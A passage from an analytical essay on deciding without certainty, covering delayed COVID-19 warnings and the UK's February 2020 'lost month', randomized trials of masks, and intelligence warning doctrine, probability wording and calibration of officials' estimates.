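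An alarm about an outbreak also hurts the country where it occurs. The South Korean MERS outbreak killed 38 people, and lost tourism alone cost the country US$2.6 billion. Governments that expect such losses have a motive to keep quiet. Michael Ryan, WHO's emergencies chief, considered this harm when he privately argued that WHO should do its own analysis to "protect China". Otherwise, he said, other countries would doubt what China told them about the spread and "take action accordingly".

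The Panel acknowledges in its reports that its judgements benefit from hindsight. Governments' lack of hindsight is a better excuse for waiting in the first week of January than in the third, when officials in Beijing were already preparing for a pandemic. It doesn't excuse withholding the genome and patient data from WHO, because that kind of delay keeps the evidence from improving while everyone waits for it.

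### After the proof arrived

Proof of human transmission did not lead most governments to act. From 30 January they had a formal declaration of emergency and published studies, and they could see Wuhan under lockdown. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response (2021) found in its summary report that too many countries took a "wait and see" approach for the following month. The Panel thought WHO could have declared the emergency on 22 January. But according to Medical Xpress (2021), it added that the world might have ended up in the same place because countries did so little with the warning.

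This makes it doubtful that a lack of proof was ever the main obstacle outside China. Some things were still uncertain in February, though. On 4 February WHO officials said that people without symptoms might shed the virus, but that they needed more detailed studies to know how often this happened and whether it infected others. Only 176 cases were then known outside China, so a government could hope that China's lockdowns would end the outbreak. Whether the public should wear masks became a separate dispute about evidence.

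The low case numbers abroad were also weaker evidence than they looked. Early testing concentrated on people who had travelled from affected areas, so it could easily miss the virus already spreading among people who had not. On 11 March, when WHO called the outbreak a pandemic, there were 118,000 reported cases in 114 countries.

Britain is the best-documented case of this second wait. The public inquiry chaired by Heather Hallett called February 2020 "a lost month" in its November 2025 report on political decisions. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, chaired none of the government's emergency meetings that month, and work slowed over the school half-term holiday, according to Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025). *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds* (Ireland, 2025) reports the inquiry's conclusion that governments had failed to appreciate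 the scale and urgency of the threat. That failing is different from asking for too much proof, and more like seeing a warning and not believing it applies to you.

On 16 March the UK government advised people to isolate and keep their distance, and on 23 March it ordered a lockdown. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* cites modelling that estimates a lockdown a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July. Tanner (2025), in *Government failures in early pandemic response cost 23,000 lives, inquiry finds*, gives this as a 48 percent reduction, which implies about 48,000 deaths without the earlier lockdown.

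Suppose infections double every seven days until a lockdown begins, then fall at a rate that doesn't depend on when it begins. Starting a week earlier would halve the number of infections at the peak, and therefore roughly halve the deaths that follow. The week mattered more if infections were doubling faster, and less if people were already staying at home after the advice of 16 March, because growth would have slowed before the lockdown. Any estimate has to assume how people would have behaved under an earlier lockdown, since nobody can observe it.

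Critics focus on this weakness. Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, in an analysis covered in GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, argue that the inquiry presented speculative modelling as settled fact. The model came from the Imperial College London team of Neil Ferguson, who had advised the government in 2020. A commentator for UnHerd (2025) accuses the inquiry of ignoring peer-reviewed research on whether lockdowns reduced deaths. The objection to the exact figure is fair, because 23,000 is more precise than the method allows. It is a model's estimate under one set of assumptions.

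With less reliance on this model, the inquiry also found that earlier restrictions might have made the 23 March lockdown shorter or unnecessary. It said the lockdowns left "lasting scars", especially on children. If both findings are right, the government's delay in February did not spare the country a drastic measure and may have made one more likely. But nobody has tested whether milder restrictions in early March would have been enough.

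## Should advice to wear masks have waited for randomized trials?

By March 2020 few governments still doubted that the coronavirus was dangerous, but they disagreed about whether healthy people should wear masks. Sceptics now wanted proof that masks worked, rather than proof of the danger, and many of them wanted it from a randomized trial.

### Why medicine ranks randomized trials first

In a randomized trial, researchers use chance to decide who receives a treatment, then compare those people with the ones who didn't. With enough participants, the two groups will be about equal in age, health, caution and everything else, including things nobody measured. If one group then does better by more than luck would explain, the treatment is probably the reason. In an observational study, people choose the treatment themselves, and those who choose it might have done better anyway. Doctors therefore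 rank randomized trials above observational studies, and both above individual cases, in what they call the evidence hierarchy.

*Social Distancing, Mask Use, and Transmission of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome* reports an observational study from Brazil in which people who said they wore masks when they went out had 87 percent less risk of symptomatic COVID-19. No large randomized trial of masks among the general public has found an effect close to that size. People who wear masks probably take other precautions too. The researchers adjusted for distancing and several other risk factors, but could not adjust for anything they had not measured.

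The best argument for waiting is a comparison with drugs. In 2020 there was public pressure to use hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, against COVID-19. Leading American scientists recommended waiting for randomized trials, which found that the drug was harmful and had no benefit. Matthews (2021), in *Mask mandates in light of DANMASK-19*, a letter about a Danish mask trial, recalls this episode and complains that officials did not hold masks to the same standard. A doctor who prescribes a useless drug exposes the patient to side effects for nothing, so it makes sense to ask for strong evidence first. People disagreed about whether a useless mask does comparable harm.

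### The dispute in spring 2020

At the start of the pandemic, the World Health Organization, the US Surgeon General and Canada's chief public health officer all discouraged people without symptoms from wearing masks, according to *Does Collective Interest or Self-Interest Motivate Mask Usage* (van der Linden and Savoie, 2020). The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention gave similar advice until 3 April 2020, when it recommended cloth face coverings in public places where people could not easily keep their distance.

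Six days later the BMJ, a British medical journal, published the best-known argument for not waiting, *Face masks for the public during the covid-19 crisis*. Greenhalgh, Schmid and colleagues (2020) conceded that the research was "sparse and contested". One review pooled ten trials of masks against influenza and found 22 percent fewer infections in the mask groups. But the 95 percent confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 49 percent fewer infections to 20 percent more. No trial they knew of had tested cloth masks, the kind CDC was recommending, among the general public.

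Greenhalgh and colleagues relied on indirect evidence rather than randomized trials. In laboratory experiments, surgical masks seemed to block airborne particles of the kind that carry the virus. Perhaps half of infections came from people who had no symptoms yet, and WHO's advice to keep masks for the sick and for health workers would have left those people unmasked. At one choir practice, 45 of the 60 people there caught COVID-19. Because deaths were rising steeply and masks were cheap, Greenhalgh and colleagues concluded that governments should apply the precautionary principle and encourage people to wear masks.

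Greenhalgh and colleagues also listed four objections: the evidence was limited, people would not wear masks properly or consistently, masks would make people feel safe enough to neglect hand-washing and distancing, and public buying would leave health workers short. They answered the objections about improper use and false security by arguing that people trying to survive a deadly pandemic would take more care than volunteers in a flu study. They answered the objection about supply by saying that a shortage is a reason to manufacture more masks.

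The answer about shortages is too quick, because factories needed time to make more masks, and in the meantime a surgical mask bought by a shopper was one a nurse could not use. In *COVID-19: The Need for Rational Use of Face Masks in Nigeria*, Ogoina (2020), a Nigerian infectious-disease doctor, described people wearing medical masks on their chins while health facilities reported running out. CDC avoided this problem by recommending cloth masks, but they were the type with the least evidence behind them.

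Graham Martin and two colleagues replied to the BMJ article, and Greenhalgh (2020) summarises and disputes their reply in *Face coverings for the public*. They argued that the precautionary principle usually means caution about a new measure that might do harm, and that here the new measure was masks. They also feared that governments would use masks to justify reopening workplaces too early. Greenhalgh answered that the principle applies equally when serious harm is already happening and a measure might reduce it. That seems right, but it means the principle supports both sides and can't settle the question, which depends on how large the benefits and harms are likely to be.

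Greenhalgh addressed the concern that masks create a false sense of security by citing two surveys in Hong Kong, in which people who wore masks in public also reported more hand-washing and distancing. This was mildly reassuring, but it is also a reason to distrust observational estimates like the Brazilian one, since mask wearers may also have been taking other precautions.

WHO declined to recommend masks for the general public until June 2020. According to *Impact of community masking on COVID-19* (Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues, 2022), it had cited the lack of randomized trials in the community and the risk of a false sense of security. WHO changed its advice without the evidence it had asked for, since no such trial against COVID-19 had yet produced results.

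### Are masks like parachutes?

Greenhalgh and colleagues ended their article by comparing masks with parachutes, which people use without waiting for a randomized trial. The comparison comes from a satirical 2003 BMJ paper in which Gordon Smith and Jill Pell searched the medical literature for randomized trials of parachutes, found none, and suggested that the strictest believers in trials should volunteer for one.

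In 2018 Robert Yeh and colleagues published that trial, also in the BMJ. They had 23 people jump from parked aircraft, from an average height of about 60 centimetres, wearing either a parachute or an empty backpack. The trial found no difference between the groups because nobody died or was seriously injured. The researchers randomized properly and reported the result accurately, but the only people willing to take part were in no danger, so the trial had no bearing on anyone falling from a great height. Greenhalgh and colleagues made a similar complaint about existing mask trials, which had mostly studied milder diseases among people with less reason to be careful.

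Parachutes are a poor model for masks. Nobody needs a trial of parachutes because almost everyone who falls from a plane without one dies, almost everyone with one lives, and no difference in the jumpers' habits could explain that. *Reevaluating Mask Effectiveness* notes that American and European drug regulators likewise treat observational studies as reliable only when the effects are large or dramatic. If masks prevent 10 or 20 percent of infections, the effect is too small to notice without a careful study, and a trial is the best way to detect it. The precautionary argument for masks doesn't need the parachute comparison, because it doesn't depend on masks obviously working.

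### What a Danish trial could detect

The first randomized trial of masks against COVID-19 in the general public took place in Denmark in April and May 2020, when few Danes wore masks and the authorities did not recommend them. Bundgaard, Bundgaard and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of Adding a Mask Recommendation to Other Public Health Measures*, recruited 6,024 adults who spent more than three hours a day outside the home. They gave half of them 50 surgical masks and advised them to wear one when out among other people. A month later, 42 people in the mask group (1.8 percent) had caught the virus, compared with 53 in the other group (2.1 percent). The odds ratio was 0.82, with a 95 percent interval from 0.54 to 1.23, so the data were consistent with anything from 46 percent fewer infections to 23 percent more.

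The interval was so wide because of the trial's size. The researchers assumed that 2 percent of unmasked volunteers would catch the virus, and they planned for an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 1 percent. Allowing for dropouts, that took about 6,000 volunteers. *Effectiveness of Adding a Mask Recommendation to Other Public Health Measures*, an appraisal of the trial on the doctors' website The Bottom Line, calls halving the risk an unrealistic hope for a single measure of this kind and says that detecting a 20 percent reduction would have taken roughly 35,000 people.

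The number of people a trial needs is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the difference between the groups. A fall in the infection rate from 2 percent to 1.6 percent is two and a half times smaller than a fall from 2 percent to 1 percent, so a trial needs more than six times as many people to detect it. By the same arithmetic, the Danish trial had less than a one-in-five chance of detecting a real reduction of 20 percent.

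The trial by Bundgaard and colleagues was therefore good evidence that masks do not halve the wearer's risk, but very weak evidence against a smaller benefit, and they said so in their conclusion. Matthews's letter calls the trial well powered, which is true only if the question is whether masks halve the risk. The same limit applies to any trial that looks for a modest effect, including the one that tested whether AI helped people do laboratory biology.

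A smaller benefit could still matter a lot in an epidemic. If a measure prevents one in five infections at each step of transmission, the fifth step produces about a third as many new infections as it otherwise would (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

The Danish trial also relied on finger-prick antibody tests that volunteers did at home. Few volunteers were really infected, so a test that wrongly flagged even one healthy person in a hundred would have produced about half of the recorded cases. These false positives would be split about equally between the two groups and would hide part of any real difference.

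### Protecting other people

A larger trial with the same design would still not have measured how well masks protect other people, because it would have counted infections only among the volunteers. Greenhalgh had argued in May 2020 that this was the more important effect. Droplets are large when they leave the mouth and soon shrink into particles that are harder to stop, so a simple cloth covering might protect other people better than it protects the wearer. The American College of Physicians' *Denmark trial measures effectiveness of adding a mask recommendation* (2020), a press release from the Danish trial's publisher, warned for the same reason that the result should not count against advice for everyone to wear masks.

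To test whether masks protect other people, researchers can give masks to sick people and follow their contacts. MacIntyre, Zhang and colleagues did this in Beijing with 245 people who had flu-like illness (*Cluster randomised controlled trial to examine medical mask use as source control*, 2016). But 43 of the 122 patients in the group without masks wore one anyway, which makes the comparison between the groups less clear.

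The other way is to randomize whole communities, so that the trial also counts infections that masks prevent in the wearers' neighbours. Abaluck and colleagues did this in 600 villages in Bangladesh with 342,183 adults, starting in November 2020. In half the villages, staff gave out free masks and reminded people to wear them in markets and mosques, and local leaders set an example. In those villages, 42 percent of people wore masks properly, compared with 13 percent in the others.

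The researchers then counted people who had both symptoms and antibodies to the virus. The rate was 0.76 percent in the villages without the programme and 0.68 percent in the villages with it, a reduction of about 9 percent. The confidence interval ran from an 18 percent reduction to almost zero. Surgical masks did slightly better, with an 11 percent reduction. The estimate for cloth masks was a 6 percent reduction, and the interval included a 10 percent increase. Nearly all the benefit in the villages with surgical masks went to people over 50.

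These figures understate what a mask does for someone who wears it, because the programme persuaded only about three more people in ten to wear one. In *A conversation with Jason Abaluck, Professor, Economics, Yale University School of Management*, Abaluck said that a larger increase in mask-wearing might be expected to prevent more infections. That is plausible, but the trial didn't test it. The trial did test the fear that masks would make people less careful, and people in the programme's villages kept their distance slightly more often than people in the other villages (29 percent against 24 percent).

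*Re-analysis on the statistical sampling biases of a mask promotion trial* raises a serious objection to the main result. It argues that the staff, who could see which villages had the programme, counted more people there. The published percentages imply that about 175,000 people in the mask villages reported on their symptoms, against about 161,000 in the others. Similar numbers had symptoms, 13,307 and 13,853, so dividing by a larger population accounts for much of the lower rate in the mask villages. If the extra people were unusually healthy, the rate would have been lower there even if masks had prevented nothing.

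Abaluck and colleagues had noticed too many 18- to 30-year-olds in the mask villages, perhaps because families described teenagers as adults to get more masks. Their result held when they left that age group out. But the effect on infections is not significant under the simpler statistical tests in the re-analysis. A small benefit still seems the most likely explanation, though the trial doesn't rule out no benefit.

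### Norway, and the Cochrane review

The clearest positive result came after the emergency, in *Personal Protective Effect of Wearing Surgical Face Masks in Public Spaces* (2024). Solberg, Fretheim and colleagues asked about half of 4,647 Norwegian adults to wear surgical masks in public places for two weeks in early 2023, and the rest to go without. In the mask group, 8.9 percent reported symptoms of a respiratory infection, against 12.2 percent in the other group (odds ratio 0.71, confidence interval 0.58 to 0.87). There were too few COVID-19 cases to tell whether masks reduced that disease, and the confidence interval ranged from 42 percent lower odds to nearly double.

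Everyone in the trial knew which group they were in and reported their own symptoms, so people who believed in masks may have overlooked a mild cough. More people also dropped out of the mask group (20.7 percent) than the other group (13.7 percent), according to the Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *Face masks reduced the risk of respiratory infection*. But the dropouts would cancel the whole difference in illness between the groups only if about a quarter of those who left the mask group had fallen ill, twice the rate among people without masks, which seems unlikely. The self-reporting is the bigger worry, and the institute's description of the results as "clear" is too confident.

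In 2023 Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, updated *Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses*. The review pooled randomized trials, including the one in Bangladesh, and concluded that wearing masks in the community probably makes little or no difference to how many people get a flu-like or COVID-like illness. Commentators took this to mean that masks don't work. That March, Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, called that reading inaccurate and misleading. She said the review had examined whether promoting mask-wearing slows the spread of viruses, and that the results were inconclusive.

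She was right to separate masks from efforts to promote them, because many people who receive a mask don't wear it. Nanque, Jensen and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of distributing locally produced cloth facemasks on COVID-19-like illness*, gave out cloth masks in randomly chosen parts of Bissau, the capital of Guinea-Bissau. 92 percent of people said they wore masks, but observers saw only about 40 percent doing so, and the areas with and without free masks hardly differed. A trial like that can usefully show a health ministry what to expect from handing out masks, but it can't show what a mask does for someone who wears it.

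### What waiting would have gained

Abaluck and colleagues collected their last blood samples around March 2021 and published in *Science* in January 2022. A government that waited for their community trial would have given no advice on masks for most of the first two years of the pandemic. The Danish trial came out sooner, in November 2020, and estimated that masks reduced infections by 18 percent. The pooled influenza estimate that Greenhalgh and colleagues had cited in April was 22 percent, with a nearly identical interval. Waiting seven months for the Danish trial would have taught officials very little about the size of the effect.

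Officials who advised against masks before trials were done went further than their evidence allowed, because they had no trial showing that masks failed. They could have said that nobody knew whether masks worked, asked people to leave surgical masks for hospitals, and suggested a cloth covering, which is roughly what the CDC did in April 2020.

It was still reasonable to ask that somebody run trials. Greenhalgh wrote in May 2020 that experiments on mass public health measures are usually impractical, but six months later Abaluck's team was randomizing villages. A government could have advised everyone to wear a mask while sending free ones to districts in random order, then compared the districts that had received them with those still waiting.

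Trials also tested optimistic claims about masks. Greenhalgh cited a model in which masks that are 60 percent effective, worn by 60 percent of people, bring the average number of people each patient infects below one. If that number starts at 2.4, the estimate she quotes, masks must block 60 percent of transmission when the infected person wears one and 60 percent of the remainder when the exposed person does (2.4 × 0.64 × 0.64 = 0.98). If they work in only one direction, each patient still infects about 1.5 people. The Danish trial makes 60 percent protection for the wearer very unlikely. *Face masks and COVID-19* points out that Hong Kong still had several epidemics in 2020, although nearly everyone there had worn masks since January.

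Advice to wear a mask didn't need an effect that large to be worthwhile. The surgical masks in the Bangladesh trial cost 13 cents each, and Abaluck and colleagues estimate that a national version of the programme would cost about $1.50 per person, or $10,000 to $52,000 for each life saved. They compare this with $205,000, an economic estimate of the value of preventing one death in Bangladesh. Even at the upper figure, the programme would have been worth its cost if masks saved only a third as many lives as estimated. If masks saved none, the country would have lost about $1.50 per person and people would have put up with some discomfort. Officials could then have withdrawn the advice, though people might have trusted their next advice a little less.

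That reasoning supports advice and free masks better than it supports requiring masks. In July 2020, Victoria, Australia, made masks compulsory in Melbourne, and police fined people who went without, according to *Viral Filtration Efficiency of Fabric Masks Compared with Surgical and N95 Masks*. A fine is a much heavier burden than a recommendation, and none of these trials tested a legal requirement. Bangladesh introduced a mask requirement in late May 2020 but barely enforced it. Within a month, the share of people observed wearing a mask had fallen from 51 to 26 percent.

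## How does warning doctrine treat judgement without certainty?

Intelligence officers who think an enemy may attack cannot run a trial to find out, as a health ministry can when it doubts whether masks work. Often the only conclusive evidence they will ever get is the attack itself. American analysts began to specialise in warning during the crises of the late 1940s and have since developed a good deal of doctrine on how to warn without proof.

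### Warning as a judgement of probability

Cynthia Grabo worked on warning for the US Department of Defense for 30 years and wrote a textbook that analysts still trained on after she retired. In *Warning Intelligence*, a short public guide from 1987, she says that nobody can prove in advance that something will happen, because human behaviour is never wholly predictable. Every warning is therefore an assessment of probability, however it is worded. Analysts list things a country would probably do before attacking, such as requisitioning transport for the army. They call each one they observe an "indication", a word Grabo likes because an indication only suggests what may happen.

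She says that analysts usually send a series of reports, which become more definite if the danger grows. People outside the profession imagine that indications pile up until analysts suddenly know an attack is coming and send one clear warning. New indications can also become less frequent in the last days before an attack, since the most visible troop movements may already be over, so someone who waits for a final burst of evidence may never get it. Plentiful evidence can even make analysts doubtful, because they ask why an enemy planning a surprise would be so obvious.

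Grabo thinks that analysts naturally put off a judgement until they have more evidence, and that those with the most rigorous academic training may find it hardest to commit themselves. Academic training teaches people to hold back a conclusion until the evidence supports it, but a warning may come too late if the analyst waits that long.

She also argues that a danger need not be probable to deserve action. If analysts had put even a 10 percent chance on a Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in early December 1941, she writes, the Navy would probably have dispersed its fleet. But she rejects always assuming the worst, because analysts who did that would lose all credibility.

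Proctor (2024), an analyst for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, seems to disagree in *The Warning Renaissance*, his study of the warning literature. One of his principles is that warning needs a mindset "focused on possibilities over probabilities". The two views fit together if analysts use possibilities to decide what to examine and probabilities to decide what to tell a leader. Knowing only that a danger is possible doesn't help a leader choose between it and the many other possible dangers.

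### Too late, or not believed

Analysts have to warn early enough for officials to protect the country, and convincingly enough that officials act. *Improving CIA Analytic Performance* (Davis, 2002) describes how hard it is to do both. Analysts who wait for evidence that an attack is imminent usually warn too late, but those who predict a crisis without hard evidence may not be believed. Critics blame analysts for failing to warn when they are too cautious and for raising false alarms when they are too bold.

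Davis, who wrote for the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, describes one way to make a judgement from limited evidence more credible. In the year before Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, American analysts repeatedly judged that Iraq was unlikely to start a war soon. They assumed that it needed several years to recover from its war with Iran, and they rarely examined this assumption because so many of them shared it. Douglas MacEachin, who later ran the CIA's analysis directorate, wanted analysts to name the assumptions a forecast depends on, which he called linchpins, and to say which ones rest on little evidence. They would also list early signs that the forecast was going wrong. An official can then question one assumption instead of accepting or rejecting the whole judgement. This also answers a demand for proof better than a more forceful warning does, because the official learns what further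 evidence would matter.

Davis (2003) argues in *Strategic Warning* that warnings are meant to limit damage, and should be judged by that rather than by whether they predict correctly. A government that is ready for an attack it doesn't foresee will usually do better than one that foresees an attack but isn't ready. Warnings therefore need less evidence, because officials can prepare for a kind of attack without knowing its date.

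An official can also believe a warning and still not act on it. Davis reads the public record as showing that, before the attacks of 11 September 2001, intelligence agencies warned that a major al-Qaeda attack inside the United States was increasingly likely, and that many responsible officials believed them. Yet the government did not take matching measures, such as tougher screening of air passengers. Davis allows for hindsight in recollections of that period. If he is right, stronger evidence of the general danger would not have helped much, because officials were unwilling to pay for the precautions. Ikani argues that warnings fall on a spectrum from complete failure to full success, and this one seems to lie somewhere between the two.

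In 1998 a commission on missile threats chaired by Donald Rumsfeld went further than Davis. It complained that analysts relied too heavily on hard evidence of what a country had already achieved. It wanted them to work out what would follow if a hostile government bought or stole a missile, as long as they could not rule that out. This rule is sensible for deciding which dangers to study, but it would be reckless for deciding when to attack, because analysts can rule out very little. Rumsfeld and another member, Paul Wolfowitz, held the top two posts at the Pentagon when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003.

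### Waiting for the top of the ladder

Copple describes three levels of increasingly clear warning in military doctrine. Strategic warning comes from high-level political evidence that an adversary is preparing for war. Operational, or ambiguous, warning comes from clearer evidence of military preparations. Tactical, or unambiguous, warning comes in the last days, when it is supposed to be clear that war will begin. For Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Copple counts Russia's public talk of annexation as part of the strategic warning, its mass troop movements as operational warning, and the field hospitals that appeared five days before the invasion as tactical warning.

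Writers define tactical and strategic warning differently. Grabo uses "tactical" for warning that the attack has begun or that the enemy can no longer call its forces back, and "strategic" for any warning early enough for countermeasures. Davis uses "tactical" for warnings about a specific attack and "strategic" for warnings about a general danger. Proctor finds the terms so inconsistent that he would phase them out. In their place he lists four jobs: looking for new threats, monitoring known ones, guiding forces during a crisis, and persuading the people who can act. Under Grabo's definition, a leader who waits for tactical warning will have almost no time to move troops.

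Copple watched American officers try to define "unambiguous warning" for a military plan. Each officer described a sign they thought would be unmistakable, and the others disputed it. After more than 90 minutes, their views were if anything further apart. A plan that begins on unambiguous warning therefore depends on a signal that the people carrying it out may not recognise.

The strategist Thomas Mahnken divides the path from an enemy's action to a response into four steps, each of which can fail:

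1. The enemy does something, and intelligence services either detect it or miss it.
2. Analysts interpret what the services have detected, rightly or wrongly.
3. Decision-makers receive the interpretation and choose whether to act.
4. Those who act may take the right measure or the wrong one.

If each of the four steps succeeded 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would succeed only about 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴). A leader who asks for clearer evidence is at the third step, so even an excellent question can bring out only information that got through the first two.

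Copple's account of the Hamas attack on Israel of 7 October 2023 shows the second step failing. Israeli intelligence had obtained Hamas's plan of attack, known as Jericho Wall, more than a year earlier. Officials dismissed it as "aspirational" and beyond Hamas's abilities. Even evidence this clear left room for a harmless explanation, because armed groups and governments write many plans that they never carry out.

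Copple concludes that military planners should stop expecting a clear warning and write plans that begin on ambiguous warning, based on the adversary's posture and readiness for war. American planners have recently begun to replace "ambiguous" and "unambiguous" warning with "warning of war" and "warning of attack". The new terms describe the expected event instead of the quality of the evidence, so they don't imply that the evidence will ever be clear. Copple welcomes the change but thinks it still leaves room for wishful thinking, presumably because planners can wait for warning of attack as they did for unambiguous warning.

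The criticism of waiting for certainty is persuasive, and the 1973 war supports it. But Copple gives no count to support the claim that there have been dozens of failures for every success like Ukraine, and says little about false alarms. Forces that move on ambiguous warning will also move in crises that would have ended peacefully.

### Numbers behind the words

If a warning is a judgement of probability, the person who receives it needs to know what probability the analyst has in mind. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, discovered that readers often didn't know. A 1951 estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65–35 in favour of an attack, but a State Department official told him he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked the colleagues who had approved the estimate with him, their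 odds ranged from 20–80 to 80–20.

Kent's 1964 article, *Words of Estimative Probability*, proposed fixed numerical meanings for words that express likelihood. "Almost certain" would mean 93 percent, give or take about six points, and "probable" would mean 75 percent, give or take about twelve. Many of his colleagues disliked the idea. Grabo mentions a later attempt to define "probable" as 60 to 90 percent, and says that such efforts met considerable resistance from people who thought them too precise for a fluid situation. The United States has since adopted fixed ranges in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (the *Analytic Standards*), and the United Kingdom has done so in its probability yardstick.

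| US directive | Range | UK yardstick | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% or more |

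The British scale leaves gaps between its ranges, which spares analysts from arguing about whether 78 percent counts as "likely" or "highly likely". Allies' scales also differ enough to cause confusion. An American reader could easily miss that a British "realistic possibility" is a little less likely than not.

Neither scale measures confidence, which analysts state separately as high, moderate or low. Copple conflates the two by matching high confidence with unambiguous warning. But an analyst with excellent sources may be highly confident that the chance of an attack is one in three.

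### The bin Laden raid

In spring 2011 American intelligence suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The evidence was circumstantial, and the occupant could also have been another senior terrorist, a drug dealer or some other rich recluse. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe a meeting that March at which President Barack Obama heard estimates of the chance that bin Laden was there. The leader of the CIA team hunting him went as high as 95 percent. Michael Morell, then deputy director of the CIA, said 60 percent. Most people seemed to be at about 80 percent, and some were as low as 30 or 40 percent.

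Obama reportedly complained that this gave him "not more certainty but more confusion". He decided the odds were about even. A week after the raid he told *60 Minutes* it was "still a 55-45 situation", in a clip that WUSF (2014) later broadcast.

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that for someone choosing between courses of action, a range of probabilities is always equivalent to a single number. In their example, the chance of drawing a red marble is 40 percent from one urn and 80 percent from another, and nobody can tell which urn is which. Someone who picks an urn at random has a 60 percent chance of drawing red (½ × 40 + ½ × 80). By the same reasoning, a president who finds estimates of 40 and 80 percent equally plausible should act as if the chance were 60 percent.

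Most people prefer known odds to unknown ones. In an experiment by the economist Daniel Ellsberg, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black marbles and the other holds an unknown mixture of red and black. Many people will pay extra to bet on red from the known urn, which implies that they think red has less than an even chance in the other one. But they will also pay extra to bet on black from the known urn, and red and black can't both have less than an even chance.

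The five figures that Obama heard (95, 80, 60, 40 and 30 percent) average 61 percent. Most people were at 80, and giving that figure more weight produces a higher average. Obama's own estimate was lower than either average, and he may have had good reasons to discount the more confident advisers. Averaging works best when advisers read the same evidence differently, as they probably did here. If two of them had separate evidence that pointed the same way, the combined estimate could reasonably be higher than either one's.

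Grabo warns that a consensus figure can be dangerous if it hides a wide spread of opinion, because the minority may have noticed something the majority missed. Her advice is compatible with Friedman and Zeckhauser's. The president needs one number to make his decision, but he also needs to hear why one adviser estimates 30 percent and another 95 percent, since their reasons may show what to check next.

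Friedman and Zeckhauser therefore want analysts to give one estimate and say how far new information might move it. Suppose Obama would have ordered the raid at any probability above 40 percent. If another month of surveillance could only have moved the estimate to somewhere between 50 and 75 percent, he would have ordered the raid either way, so waiting would have gained him nothing. If the month might have produced a photograph of the man's face, the estimate could have gone to nearly zero or nearly 100 percent. Waiting might then have been worthwhile, depending on the risk that bin Laden would move or that news of the search would leak. The disagreement among Obama's advisers was not in itself a reason to wait. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (2012), Friedman and Zeckhauser had already objected that much intelligence work tries to eliminate uncertainty, which is often impossible.

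American forces found bin Laden in the compound and killed him. That doesn't show that 95 percent was the right estimate and 60 percent the wrong one, because an event with a 60 percent chance happens more often than not. One needs many of someone's estimates to judge whether they are any good.

### How far to trust a feeling of certainty

Scholars have disagreed about whether national security officials are too sure of themselves or too cautious, and a 2025 study by Friedman tested this with more than 60,000 judgements. He surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners at four defence colleges. Each estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

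A fixed scale makes an analyst's meaning clear, but the analyst can still be wrong. Statements that the officials thought had a 90 percent chance of being true were true 58 percent of the time. Even when they were completely certain that a statement was true or false, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. When some of them used words instead of numbers, 32 percent of the statements they called "almost certain" were false.

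Friedman scored each person by the squared gap between the estimate and the truth, so lower scores are better. An official who gave 90 percent to a true statement would score 0.01, and one who gave 90 percent to a false statement would score 0.81. Someone who answered "50 percent" to everything would score 0.25. The officials averaged 0.28, and about two-thirds of them did worse than 0.25. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their excessive certainty cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge. Of the officials, 96 percent would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer.

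The officials Friedman surveyed also tended to overestimate the chance that whatever statement they were shown was true. He asked some of them for the chance that the armed group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others for the chance that ISIS had killed more. The average answers to such pairs should add up to 100 percent, but across 280 questions they added up to 110 percent. A leader who asks only "Is he going to attack?" may therefore get a higher estimate than one who also asks about other explanations.

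Officials who spent about two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence scored better than those who did not (0.274 versus 0.291, where lower is better), but still worse than if they had answered "50 percent" every time.

These were quick answers in a classroom, and analysts who work carefully may do better. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts that found them too cautious. The choice of questions also matters, because a survey with many surprising facts will make anyone look overconfident. So leaders shouldn't use the 58 percent to convert an intelligence agency's "90 percent" into a truer figure. They also shouldn't raise every low estimate, as Friedman suggests when he advises officials to treat an "unlikely" outcome as closer to 40 percent than to 10. That would greatly exaggerate the chance of rare events such as invasions, and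 Friedman notes that foreign policy analysts already tend to overrate the chance that the status quo will change.

The study is still a strong reason not to treat a feeling of certainty as evidence. This applies as much to a leader who feels sure that a warning is false, as Stalin seems to have felt in 1941, as to an analyst who feels sure that it is true. The study also suggests that demanding certainty from advisers is dangerous, because those who say they are certain will win the argument and may just be the most overconfident.

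### Acting in steps

A leader who can't be certain can still prepare in stages, taking cheap measures on weak evidence and expensive ones only as the evidence improves. American forces, for instance, have five levels of readiness, from DEFCON 5 in normal peacetime to DEFCON 1 when nuclear war is imminent. Davis compares a government to a homeowner who can't know when a burglar will come but still installs good lights and locks, and an alarm to cut short any break-in. If the neighbourhood becomes a more attractive target, the residents organise patrols.

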